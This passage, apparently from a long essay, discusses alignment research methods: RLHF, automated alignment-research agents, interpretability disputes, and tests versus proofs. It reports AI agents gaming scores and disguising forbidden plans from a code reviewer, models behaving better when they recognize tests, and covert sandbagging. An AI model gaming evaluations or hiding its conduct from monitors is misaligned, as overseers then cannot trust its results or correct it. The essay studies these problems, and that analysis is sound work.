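The best-known result of this approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which lets people train a system toward a goal they can recognize but can't write down. In 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the move from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

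The choices train a second network, called the reward model, which gives every clip or answer a number r. It predicts that a person will prefer A to B with probability

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

so if A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance is 73 percent. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. For a language model, training then looks for the model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible on average, over prompts x and the model's answers y:

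r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training. The second term penalizes answers that were very unlikely under the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the language model would drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates.

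In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's answers to train a reward model. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions. Most of the improvement probably came from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

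RLHF came with no guarantee and little explanation, and experiments also showed where it fails. In 2020 an OpenAI group trained models to summarize posts and varied how hard they optimized against the reward model. Mild optimization improved the summaries, but with stronger optimization the reward model's predicted scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less. The method also depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A contractor who can't follow a proof will reward one that looks convincing, and users often like answers that agree with them. Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving had justified RLHF as a step toward methods, such as debate, for supervising systems that know more than their judges, but that next step has proved much harder.

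### Handing the experiments to AI

By 2026 some of these experiments were quick and cheap enough for AI systems to run on their own. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on agents they had built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set to work on ten kinds of bad behavior: flattering users' mistaken beliefs, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, deceiving, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, leaking private information, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and hiding uncertainty.

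For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score, and tried again. They could see one another's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations of these rules.

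The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers. For each benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule, the closed fraction is

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the fractions of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and takes the root. Fractions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.27. If any fraction were zero, the score would be zero, so an agent couldn't win by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

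On all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to larger models, which were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals (4.5 times for deception). The methods also reduced bad behavior in most open-ended audits, in which another AI invents scenarios and tries to provoke the failure. The variety of tests mattered, because agents that optimized a single benchmark found nothing that carried over.

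The improvements were often partial. In comparison runs on flattery, the full set-up closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap. The check for side effects was also weak. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but with only 200 or 300 questions per test, the check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and with five of them the fall was 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was within its margin of error, but all ten scores would be unlikely to fall if the methods did not impair this ability.

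For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures, had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for side effects. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

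Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The agents' result for each failure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and because the scores are noisy, the best one is partly luck. The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The comparison shows how much an agent gains from repeated attempts at about $4 an hour, versus $150 for a person, but a researcher given as many attempts might have done as well. Chen and colleagues also warn that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas.

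They also caution that benchmark scores only stand in for behavior in real use, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks. The agents have no score to improve if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, the agent copied the format of a test into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

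In a further trial, an agent built from Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent in audits covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The best recipe used only about 2,400 examples. Many people hope that each generation of AI will help align the next in this way. But the audit scores mean less if the model can tell that it is being audited.

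### When a model recognizes the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce covert behavior, such as secretly withholding information or underperforming on purpose. They taught two of OpenAI's models to read and reason about a set of rules against such behavior before acting. In one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across 26 kinds of test.

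But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models behaved covertly less often if it described the situation as a test and more often if it described it as real. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests. Tests of handwritten digit recognition can't have this problem, because a network that classifies digits can't recognize that it is being tested.

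An invented example shows how much this weakens a good result. Suppose a company thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its new model is aligned. An aligned model passes the company's test 99 percent of the time, and a misaligned one passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance that the model is aligned is

(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × q).

If misaligned models pass 30 percent of the time, a pass raises the company's confidence that its model is aligned from 0.70 to about 0.89. If they recognize the test and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises it only to 0.72. More tests help only if they can fail in different ways. Passing ten independent tests, each with a 90 percent pass rate for misaligned models, would raise confidence to about 0.86. But a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the others, so ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

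A failure is much more informative. An aligned model fails this test 1 percent of the time, so even if a misaligned one fails only 10 percent of the time, a single failure lowers confidence that the model is aligned from 0.70 to about 0.19. A failure can therefore be a good reason to stop a release even when a pass would be a poor reason to go ahead. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want a pass, so the decision is fairly good evidence that the tests revealed a serious problem, but it is not evidence that models that passed earlier tests were safe.

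Researchers can try to make the tests harder to recognize or make the model less able to recognize them. The second method requires looking inside the network, and in late 2025 researchers disagreed about how far to look.

### How much of the network to understand

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Many people in the field hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said that it had moved away from this goal during the previous year. The team now picks problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on "proxy tasks", tasks on current models that resemble those problems. It advises trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model directly or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when these fail. The team still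 supports research driven by curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit and ending with a proxy task to check that the finding is real.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used test recognition as one of its cases for the change. Researchers at Anthropic wanted to know how a version of Claude would behave if it did not suspect a test, and they found that simple steering worked better than more complicated techniques. To steer a model, researchers record the network's internal activity on text that is about being tested and on text that is not, then subtract the difference while the model runs. In the invented example, steering that worked perfectly might bring q back down from 0.9 toward 0.3, so that a pass would be informative again. Researchers can do this without knowing how the network represents everything else, but they need some way to check that the steering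 removed the suspicion and not just the words that expressed it.

In an interview excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said that full understanding of networks "hasn't really panned out". He thinks networks contain too much messy detail for anyone to give the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing that reports of the death of full understanding "have been greatly exaggerated". He pointed to networks that his team had trained with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero. In such a network, the team could trace how the model decides whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One part detects the opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part copies that information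 to the end of the text. Gao argues that this sort of understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on when a model misbehaves. A method that only works on a proxy task can stop working without anyone knowing why. These sparse networks are small, however, and need far more computation than ordinary networks of the same ability.

Other critics asked what the pragmatic program was supposed to lead to. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that full understanding could give guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, while pragmatic work seems only to make existing strategies somewhat more effective. A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for, just as Newton could not have planned mechanics by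 asking which applications it would have within ten years.

The Newton example is weakened by the fact that we remember the curious people who succeeded. Gao's argument is better because it concerns how useful a finding is once somebody has it. Because the digit classifier that averages images had an explanation, an engineer could predict that it would fail on shifted images. Steering has worked in some cases, but nobody can yet predict when it will stop working. But Nanda's team can use steering on the models that companies are releasing now, while nobody has a full account of even a moderately large network. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It agrees with the pragmatic side that researchers must measure real behavior, but argues that both sides miss something. It favors training one network to interpret another, an approach that still aims to cover the whole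 model but scores the interpreter on its predictions.

### The charge that alignment research sped up AI

Another objection concerns the consequences of experiments rather than what they can show. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and later worked at OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning as a result.

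Ngo builds the case from particular projects. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger versions of GPT, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with. Some alignment researchers there worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because being able to look things up might make a model more honest. ChatGPT grew out of this work, and a researcher from the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Irving helped start the company's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described training a general assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and presented this as tackling alignment directly. In Ngo's reading, Anthropic had to invent the assistant before it could align one.

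Ngo says he can't reliably judge whether faster progress in AI has been bad for the world. He blames researchers who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, did nearly the opposite, and justified it with arguments flexible enough to excuse almost anything. He thinks many of them, himself included, wanted to be near money, prestige and power.

One of those arguments is about "overhangs". Its proponents say that if people hold back now, easy improvements will accumulate and somebody will make them all at once later, at a more dangerous time, so speeding up today would slow the later stages. Ngo replies that people apply this argument to whatever they happen to be working on and assume that something else will limit progress. A commenter answered that Ngo had misstated the claim. According to the commenter, everyone accepts that early work brings dangerous systems sooner, but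 the world will have fewer chips when they arrive, so the step from dangerous to very dangerous will take longer. This logic is right, but it assumes that the supply of chips grows roughly independently of AI progress, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous sums into building more of them. By Ngo's figures, AI investment made up 39 percent of real growth in the American economy in the first nine months of 2025.

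Christiano has defended his own part by saying that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, without RLHF. Ngo finds this hard to believe given the InstructGPT result, and says the 175-billion-parameter model in that comparison had already been trained on such examples. This seems mistaken, because OpenAI's paper presents the larger model as GPT-3. InstructGPT had learned from both sample answers and feedback, and GPT-3 from neither, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, noted that InstructGPT, the smaller model, had been trained on the preferences of the people who then judged it. Ngo accepted that this could shrink the hundredfold figure considerably, but he still finds it suspicious that Christiano left a result from his own line of work out of his assessment.

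The fullest reply came from Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that are hard to check. In a comment under *What just happened?*, he defends the order in which the experimenters worked. If someone trains a model with debate and it improves, they need to know whether the debate helped or whether the human judgments alone would have produced the same improvement, and they can only learn that from an earlier experiment with plain RLHF. He also thinks that fields which neglect practical tests are prone to fads, and that researchers who avoid every question that touches on capabilities can't do good science.

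Marks agreed that he should change his policy if people who followed it had made things worse, but he isn't convinced that they did. Current AIs could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and they are somewhat useful on tasks that can't be scored automatically. Any of these could have gone worse. Ngo answered that most of this was luck, and that a good outcome doesn't prove the strategy was good. Neither can show what would have happened otherwise, so evidence is least likely to settle this part of the dispute.

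Some evidence bears on the narrower claim that the two kinds of research have merged. The 2024 paper "Safetywashing" compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. One of its writers reports, in the comments under Ngo's post, that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capability, including those for human preferences. A developer could therefore improve on these just by building a more capable model. The other half measured something else, so the two kinds of research have not merged entirely. "Safetywashing" recommends that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark publish its correlation with general capability. This is a better test than asking researchers about their motives.

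Staying out also has drawbacks. Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague studies systems made of many interacting agents, recalled in the same discussion that in early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models better at long tasks. It published none of them, got almost no credit for holding back, and had trouble raising money for some time. Ngo wants a smaller community that gives credit for such restraint, but several people doubted that most researchers could keep it up.

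The charge also applies to the newest experimental work. Ngo's *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists building automated alignment researchers among strategies that seem likely to repeat earlier mistakes. The agents in the August 2026 study propose a training method, run it, read the score and try again, and they would do the same if the score measured programming skill. Making them better at alignment research will probably also make them better at training models to program. This is a drawback of the research, but it doesn't make the findings false.

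Ngo praises work on surprising behavior in trained networks, such as double descent, when people do it to understand what is happening. He objects to research that only tests whether a method works, because the result provides so little information. Even Yudkowsky had approved of OpenAI's summarizing experiment at the time, because the researchers expected their method to fail under too much optimization and measured where it did. Ngo acknowledged this as evidence against his own view, and wrote that it moved him somewhat toward thinking that the early work on human feedback had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

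## Whether the neural-network lesson applies to alignment

People who bring up neural networks in the dispute over alignment seldom write out their argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner came close in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, where he wrote that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical" and that he expected researchers to align deep learning systems in a similar way. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

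1. Neural networks won although nobody could prove that they would work.
2. So test results are a better guide to machine-learning methods than proofs.
3. Aligning a neural network is a machine-learning problem like any other.
4. So alignment researchers should experiment and not wait for a theory.

Neural networks succeeded without a theory of training or generalization, but the engineers who relied on them still had the guarantee that a held-out test set gives. That was enough for a post office to rely on a digit-reading program that nobody could explain, provided that later digits came from the same source as the test set.

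Test results are a better guide than theory only under some conditions. The lack of a proof was no evidence against neural networks, but test results also misled people, about plain networks in 1998 and later about pre-training. They were a good guide when one method won by a large margin on a test its developers had not designed, as with ImageNet.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that alignment is the same kind of problem. If it is, alignment research must have some equivalent of the held-out images that were used to test digit recognition. The conclusion also conflates the two decisions that Laudan distinguished. Someone can accept the argument as a reason to fund experiments but not as a reason to release a model.

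### Five possible differences

Digit recognition and alignment may differ in whether the score measures what people want, whether the system can react to the test, whether people can correct errors, how closely the test cases resemble later use, and how much time is available.

The post office wants fewer misread digits, which its test measures directly. Alignment sometimes has measures almost as direct. Developers can measure how often a model flatters users or cheats on a task, as Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). But they also want a model that is honest when nobody can check, and raters can score only answers they can judge. In the comments on Carlsmith's piece, one reader contrasted this with capabilities work, where a company can eventually look at objective measures such as revenue. Revenue doesn't measure whether a model is aligned, and flattery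 may even increase it.

Language models sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it, which a digit classifier can't do. This ability will probably grow along with their others, so scaling, which made neural networks succeed, is likely to make this problem worse.

Carlsmith writes that capabilities researchers can try again after a failed training run. A critical flaw in a safety case, the argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe, may leave no second chance. Soares shares this worry.

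If a company runs a million independent test tasks without a disaster, it can be 95 percent confident only that the true disaster rate is below about 3 in a million. At that rate, a clean run would still happen about 5 percent of the time, because (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. A system that does 100 million tasks a day could therefore still cause 300 disasters a day. Misreading 300 letters in 100 million would be a superb record, but the same error rate would be intolerable if nobody could undo the errors. A capabilities researcher also needs to find only one method that works, while an alignment researcher has to rule out every serious way of failing.

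The test images were informative because future digits resemble past ones. Recht's new ImageNet photographs showed how easily that condition can fail, although the old test had ranked the models in nearly the right order. Test results may carry over in alignment too, since the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also helped larger models. But the larger models faced the same sort of test as the small ones. Soares's worry about Bob, the mock dictator, concerns a system with options that no tested system had, and neither result covers that case.

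The delay in adopting neural networks also did little harm. Fourteen years passed between LeCun's 1998 comparison and the ImageNet result, and people used other methods in the meantime. Nobody knows whether alignment has that long. A short deadline makes it harder to rely on theory, because theorists were still working in the 2020s on Breiman's 1995 question of why huge networks don't overfit. It also makes it harder to rely on learning from experience, because the most important experiments would be on systems that don't exist yet, and their results may come too late to act on.

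The lesson therefore applies best to failures that people can see, measure and reverse in systems much like today's, such as flattery or leaks of private data. It applies least to a capable system that hides its aims, because passing a test gives far less assurance about such a system than it gave the post office. The history of neural networks can't settle whether theory would do better in that case.

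### Whether high stakes require proof

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from these differences. They argue that if a single failure could be irreversible and testing cannot rule it out, only a proof is enough. Researchers who want such proofs, including Dalrymple and his colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), accept that a guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes formal verification as a 100 percent guarantee "given specified assumptions".

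Some correct proofs have left out something important. Researchers had proved that the key exchange in WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could trick a device into reinstalling a key it was already using, which reset a counter and let the attacker decrypt messages. The key stayed secret, as the theorem implied, but the proof did not cover how devices install it.

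Geologists made a related mistake about continental drift. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, recalls that in the 1920s and 1930s "apparently rigorous" geophysical demonstrations counted against Alfred Wegener's theory, because the forces needed to move the continents would have been impossibly large. The calculations assumed, roughly, that continents would have to plow through a rigid ocean floor. In fact, continents and ocean floor move together as parts of plates, over slowly creeping rock. Most geologists concluded that the continents did not move, although the demonstrations ruled out only one way they could have moved.

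Proofs have a much better record where people can write down exactly what they want. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah fed random programs to a range of C compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and found errors in all of them. One of these compilers, CompCert, came with a proof that its central stages are correct, and the group found errors only in the parts the proof did not cover. But nobody has a specification of good advice to a government that is as precise as the specification of a compiler.

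To protect against wrong assumptions, Dalrymple and his colleagues propose that the world model should, where feasible, allow for a wider range of events than will ever happen. For the insulin pump, the equations could let a patient's response to insulin vary twice as much as any real patient's does, which might cover the patient with flu. But a wider range makes it harder to prove that any useful pump keeps blood sugar within the limits, and this trade-off would be much more severe for an AI whose surroundings include people.

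The most immediate uses for proofs are in the software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification for the infrastructure developers use to train and run AI. For example, engineers might prove that no program inside a sealed test environment can open an outside connection, which would eliminate a whole class of weaknesses instead of patching them one at a time. Verifying software used to take a few specialists an enormous amount of work, but AI coding agents may greatly reduce it. The Singapore document acknowledges that nobody can yet use proofs to give strong assurances about how frontier systems themselves behave.

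When neither tests nor proofs can give enough assurance, high stakes are a reason not to build or release the system. Anyone who demands a proof that nobody can supply is in effect recommending a halt, and it is clearer to recommend one openly, as Soares does.

### One famous success

There is also selection bias, since people remember neural networks, like LeCun's examples of the telescope and the steam engine, because they worked. Suppose that in 1995 there were a hundred methods with some good results and no theory. If each had a 5 percent chance of lasting success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. With a 50 percent chance each, it would be practically 100 percent. Someone who hears only that one such method succeeded therefore learns almost nothing about whether unexplained methods usually succeed.

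A fairer sample would start from a list of algorithms made before anyone knew which would succeed. Prechelt's survey of neural-network articles could serve as one, but nobody seems to have counted how many of its algorithms people still use.

The story of a stubborn minority that turned out to be right has the same weakness, as Kitcher's two historical cases illustrate. In the early 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. By the 1790s only a handful, including Joseph Priestley, still held this mistaken belief. In the 1930s a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Wegener's theory of continental drift after most of their colleagues had rejected it, and they turned out to be right. Nobody could have told which group was right by how long it held out. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio's persistence with neural networks likewise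 looked justified only afterward.

In *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022), Beren Millidge argues that almost every science became a real one when its practitioners found a way to gather reliable evidence. Because his evidence covers many fields, it supports experiments better than one episode in machine learning does, although it too starts from fields that succeeded. It still supports a weaker conclusion than the four-step argument's. Millidge wants experiments partly as material for a theory, because he thinks only a theory would be general enough to cover systems that nobody has built. He also thinks theory and practice have to keep correcting each other.

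The selection problem matters less in deciding what to work on. A 5 percent chance of success might be a good reason for somebody to study an unexplained method, though it would be a terrible reason to rely on one.

### Research that people can check

Carlsmith classifies research by how people judge whether it is good, rather than by whether it uses theorems or experiments. In what he calls "number-go-up" tasks, they check whether a precise measure improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, which for him includes biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was good, whether the explanation fits other data, and what new predictions it makes. He also puts mathematics in this category because people are good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

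Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how people can check it, not on the kind of thinking involved. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but physicists could test it, so he does not count it as conceptual research. He does count logical induction, presumably because mathematicians can check the proofs but not whether the paper defines the right thing. By this definition, the dispute over SVMs and neural networks was between two kinds of work that people could check.

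Most alignment experiments are normal science in Carlsmith's sense, and he thinks they are unusually easy to do well because researchers can examine a network's internals as well as its behavior and run tests at the speed of a computer. He therefore expects AI systems to be able to take over this work and do it as well as the best human experts, and he wants to use them to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties arrive at those results with the model's help. If a procedure such as debate works there, people have some reason to trust it on questions that nobody can answer yet. Carlsmith admits that such trials are harder to run in philosophy, where there are fewer agreed answers, though philosophers often agree on whether an argument is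 good.

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which was close to number-go-up work, fits the first half of this plan but provides no evidence about the second.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science already depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signaling molecules and found about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. The commenter thinks the shorter figure measures how fast the molecules drift out of the gap between cells, and that people had tacitly assumed that the molecules disappear mainly through reabsorption. Carlsmith answered that if an AI suggested this explanation, scientists could probably test it. The commenter replied that the problem arises when the AI suggests nothing. A person who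 asks whether an analysis leaves out something important can usually check an omission the AI names, but has nothing to check if the AI says the analysis looks fine.

This objection is most serious for safety cases, because they can fail through a danger nobody thought to list. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgment. He answers that other sciences have the same difficulty, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to overcome it. That is plausible for omissions that eventually cost money, such as a wrong measurement in drug research, but less plausible for the omissions that matter most here. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* also argues that safety research is not drastically different from other research, but it grants that nobody can safely test a technique on a superintelligent system.

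Another objection is that experiments can't supply the very deep understanding that a superintelligence would require. Its proponents argue that rocket engineers have to understand rockets very well because the forces are so great. Carlsmith agrees that building a superintelligence safely probably requires deep understanding, but he asks how much of the research behind rockets and nuclear reactors was impossible to check by experiment or calculation. Physicists reached a deep understanding by testing their theories.

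### A science of deep learning

In 2023 some people in the field argued for seeking that kind of understanding of neural networks in particular. They saw a trade-off between tractability and robustness. Each assumption about future AI gives researchers more to prove or measure, but the results don't apply if the assumption is false. Experiments on current chatbots may assume too much, since they rely on future systems resembling the language models of 2023. Agent foundations, which assumes that future systems will be agents of some kind, may assume too little. A "science of deep learning" assumes only that they will be neural networks, and looks for regularities that hold for networks in general.

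One example is the quantization model from Max Tegmark's group at MIT, in which a network learns separate skills one after another, the most useful first. Suppose the k-th skill matters in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A network that has learned the first n skills still fails in cases that need the others, and adding up those shares gives a loss roughly proportional to n^(−α). This would account for the power laws that people observe when they train larger networks. The model also bears on Soares's sharp left turn. If a small set of skills made a system generally intelligent, the network would learn that set early because it would be so useful, and a sudden leap late in training would be unlikely. Other researchers dispute findings of this kind, but they can test them on existing networks.

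Critics point out that the first powerful neural networks may design successors that are not neural networks, and that anything people learn about gradient descent might then no longer apply. Defenders can reply that a trustworthy first generation could help with the next. The proposal also does not settle what goals an AI should have.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) narrows the program to training data. Developers shape a model's behavior largely by choosing what it learns from. The paper argues that aligning a model this way requires knowing how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behavior in new situations. It answers the objections that such knowledge may be unnecessary or unattainable by arguing that a shallow, empirical understanding of earlier dangerous technologies was not enough to keep people safe. This is a reason to want the knowledge,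 but it is less clear whether anyone can get it, since learning mechanics does not yet predict a model's motives.

### Dividing the researchers

A field doesn't have to choose one approach for everybody. Kitcher asks how a ruler who wanted the truth as soon as possible would assign scientists to methods. In his fable, chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule agree that X-ray photographs give a scientist a better chance than building models by guesswork. They all use X-rays, and they "are still working on the problem." Each chemist chose reasonably, but the group made a mistake, because once many chemists were using X-rays, one more added very little.

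In his simplest model, a program with n researchers succeeds with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k sets how quickly extra people help. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and two programs, both with k = 1/20. The experimental one has p = 0.5, and the theoretical one has p = 0.2. With all 100 in the experimental program, the chance of success is 0.5(1 − e^(−5)), or about 0.50. With 60 there, it is still 0.475, and the other 40 give the theoretical program a chance of 0.173. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one program succeeds is

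1 − (1 − 0.475)(1 − 0.173) ≈ 0.57.

The field gains 7 points by moving 40 people to a program that everyone considers worse.

Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. In that case the best number for the first program is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the total number of researchers. Here that is about 59. The size of the gain depends heavily on how the outcomes are related:

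| Relation between the outcomes | All 100 in the first program | 60 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The programs never both succeed | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| The second succeeds only if the first does | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Experiments and theory may fail for different reasons, since theory is partly a bet that lessons from today's models will not carry over to future ones. That would favor dividing researchers between the two. But dividing them would gain little or nothing if both failed for a shared reason, such as companies ignoring every safety result.

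A short deadline also favors concentrating researchers in one program. If the researchers have only a fifth of the time, and so each does a fifth as much work, k falls to 1/100. Putting all 100 in the first program then gives a 0.32 chance of success, compared with 0.28 for the 60/40 split.

Some programs may also need a critical mass. In Kitcher's second model, a program's chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then quickly, then levels off. If a program needs 40 people to reach its full chance of success, 10 people give it only about 16 percent of that chance. The handful of people who have tried original approaches to alignment theory may have been too few to reach that critical mass. If so, their failure shows little about what a larger group could do.

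Kitcher argues that ambition can divide researchers well between programs without a central planner. Suppose a successful program wins a prize that every member has an equal chance of collecting. People then leave a crowded program for an emptier one whenever moving improves their own odds. In the example, they settle with 79 people in one program and 21 in the other. If the outcomes are independent, this gives a 0.56 chance that at least one program succeeds, almost as good as the planned split. This works only if success is rewarded equally in both programs. Funders can see a benchmark score improve within months but may wait decades to find out whether a theorem about agents was useful, so ambition in alignment research probably draws people away from theory.

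Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have argued that slightly weakening two of Kitcher's assumptions changes the model's behavior, according to Weisberg's page *Division of Cognitive Labor*. Those assumptions are, roughly, that scientists know how their colleagues are distributed and how likely each program is to succeed. Alignment researchers disagree about the programs' chances of success more than about almost anything else. If the theoretical program's p is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the 60/40 split gives practically the same chance of success as putting everybody in the first program. Moving only 15 people to theory would still raise that chance by about one percentage point.
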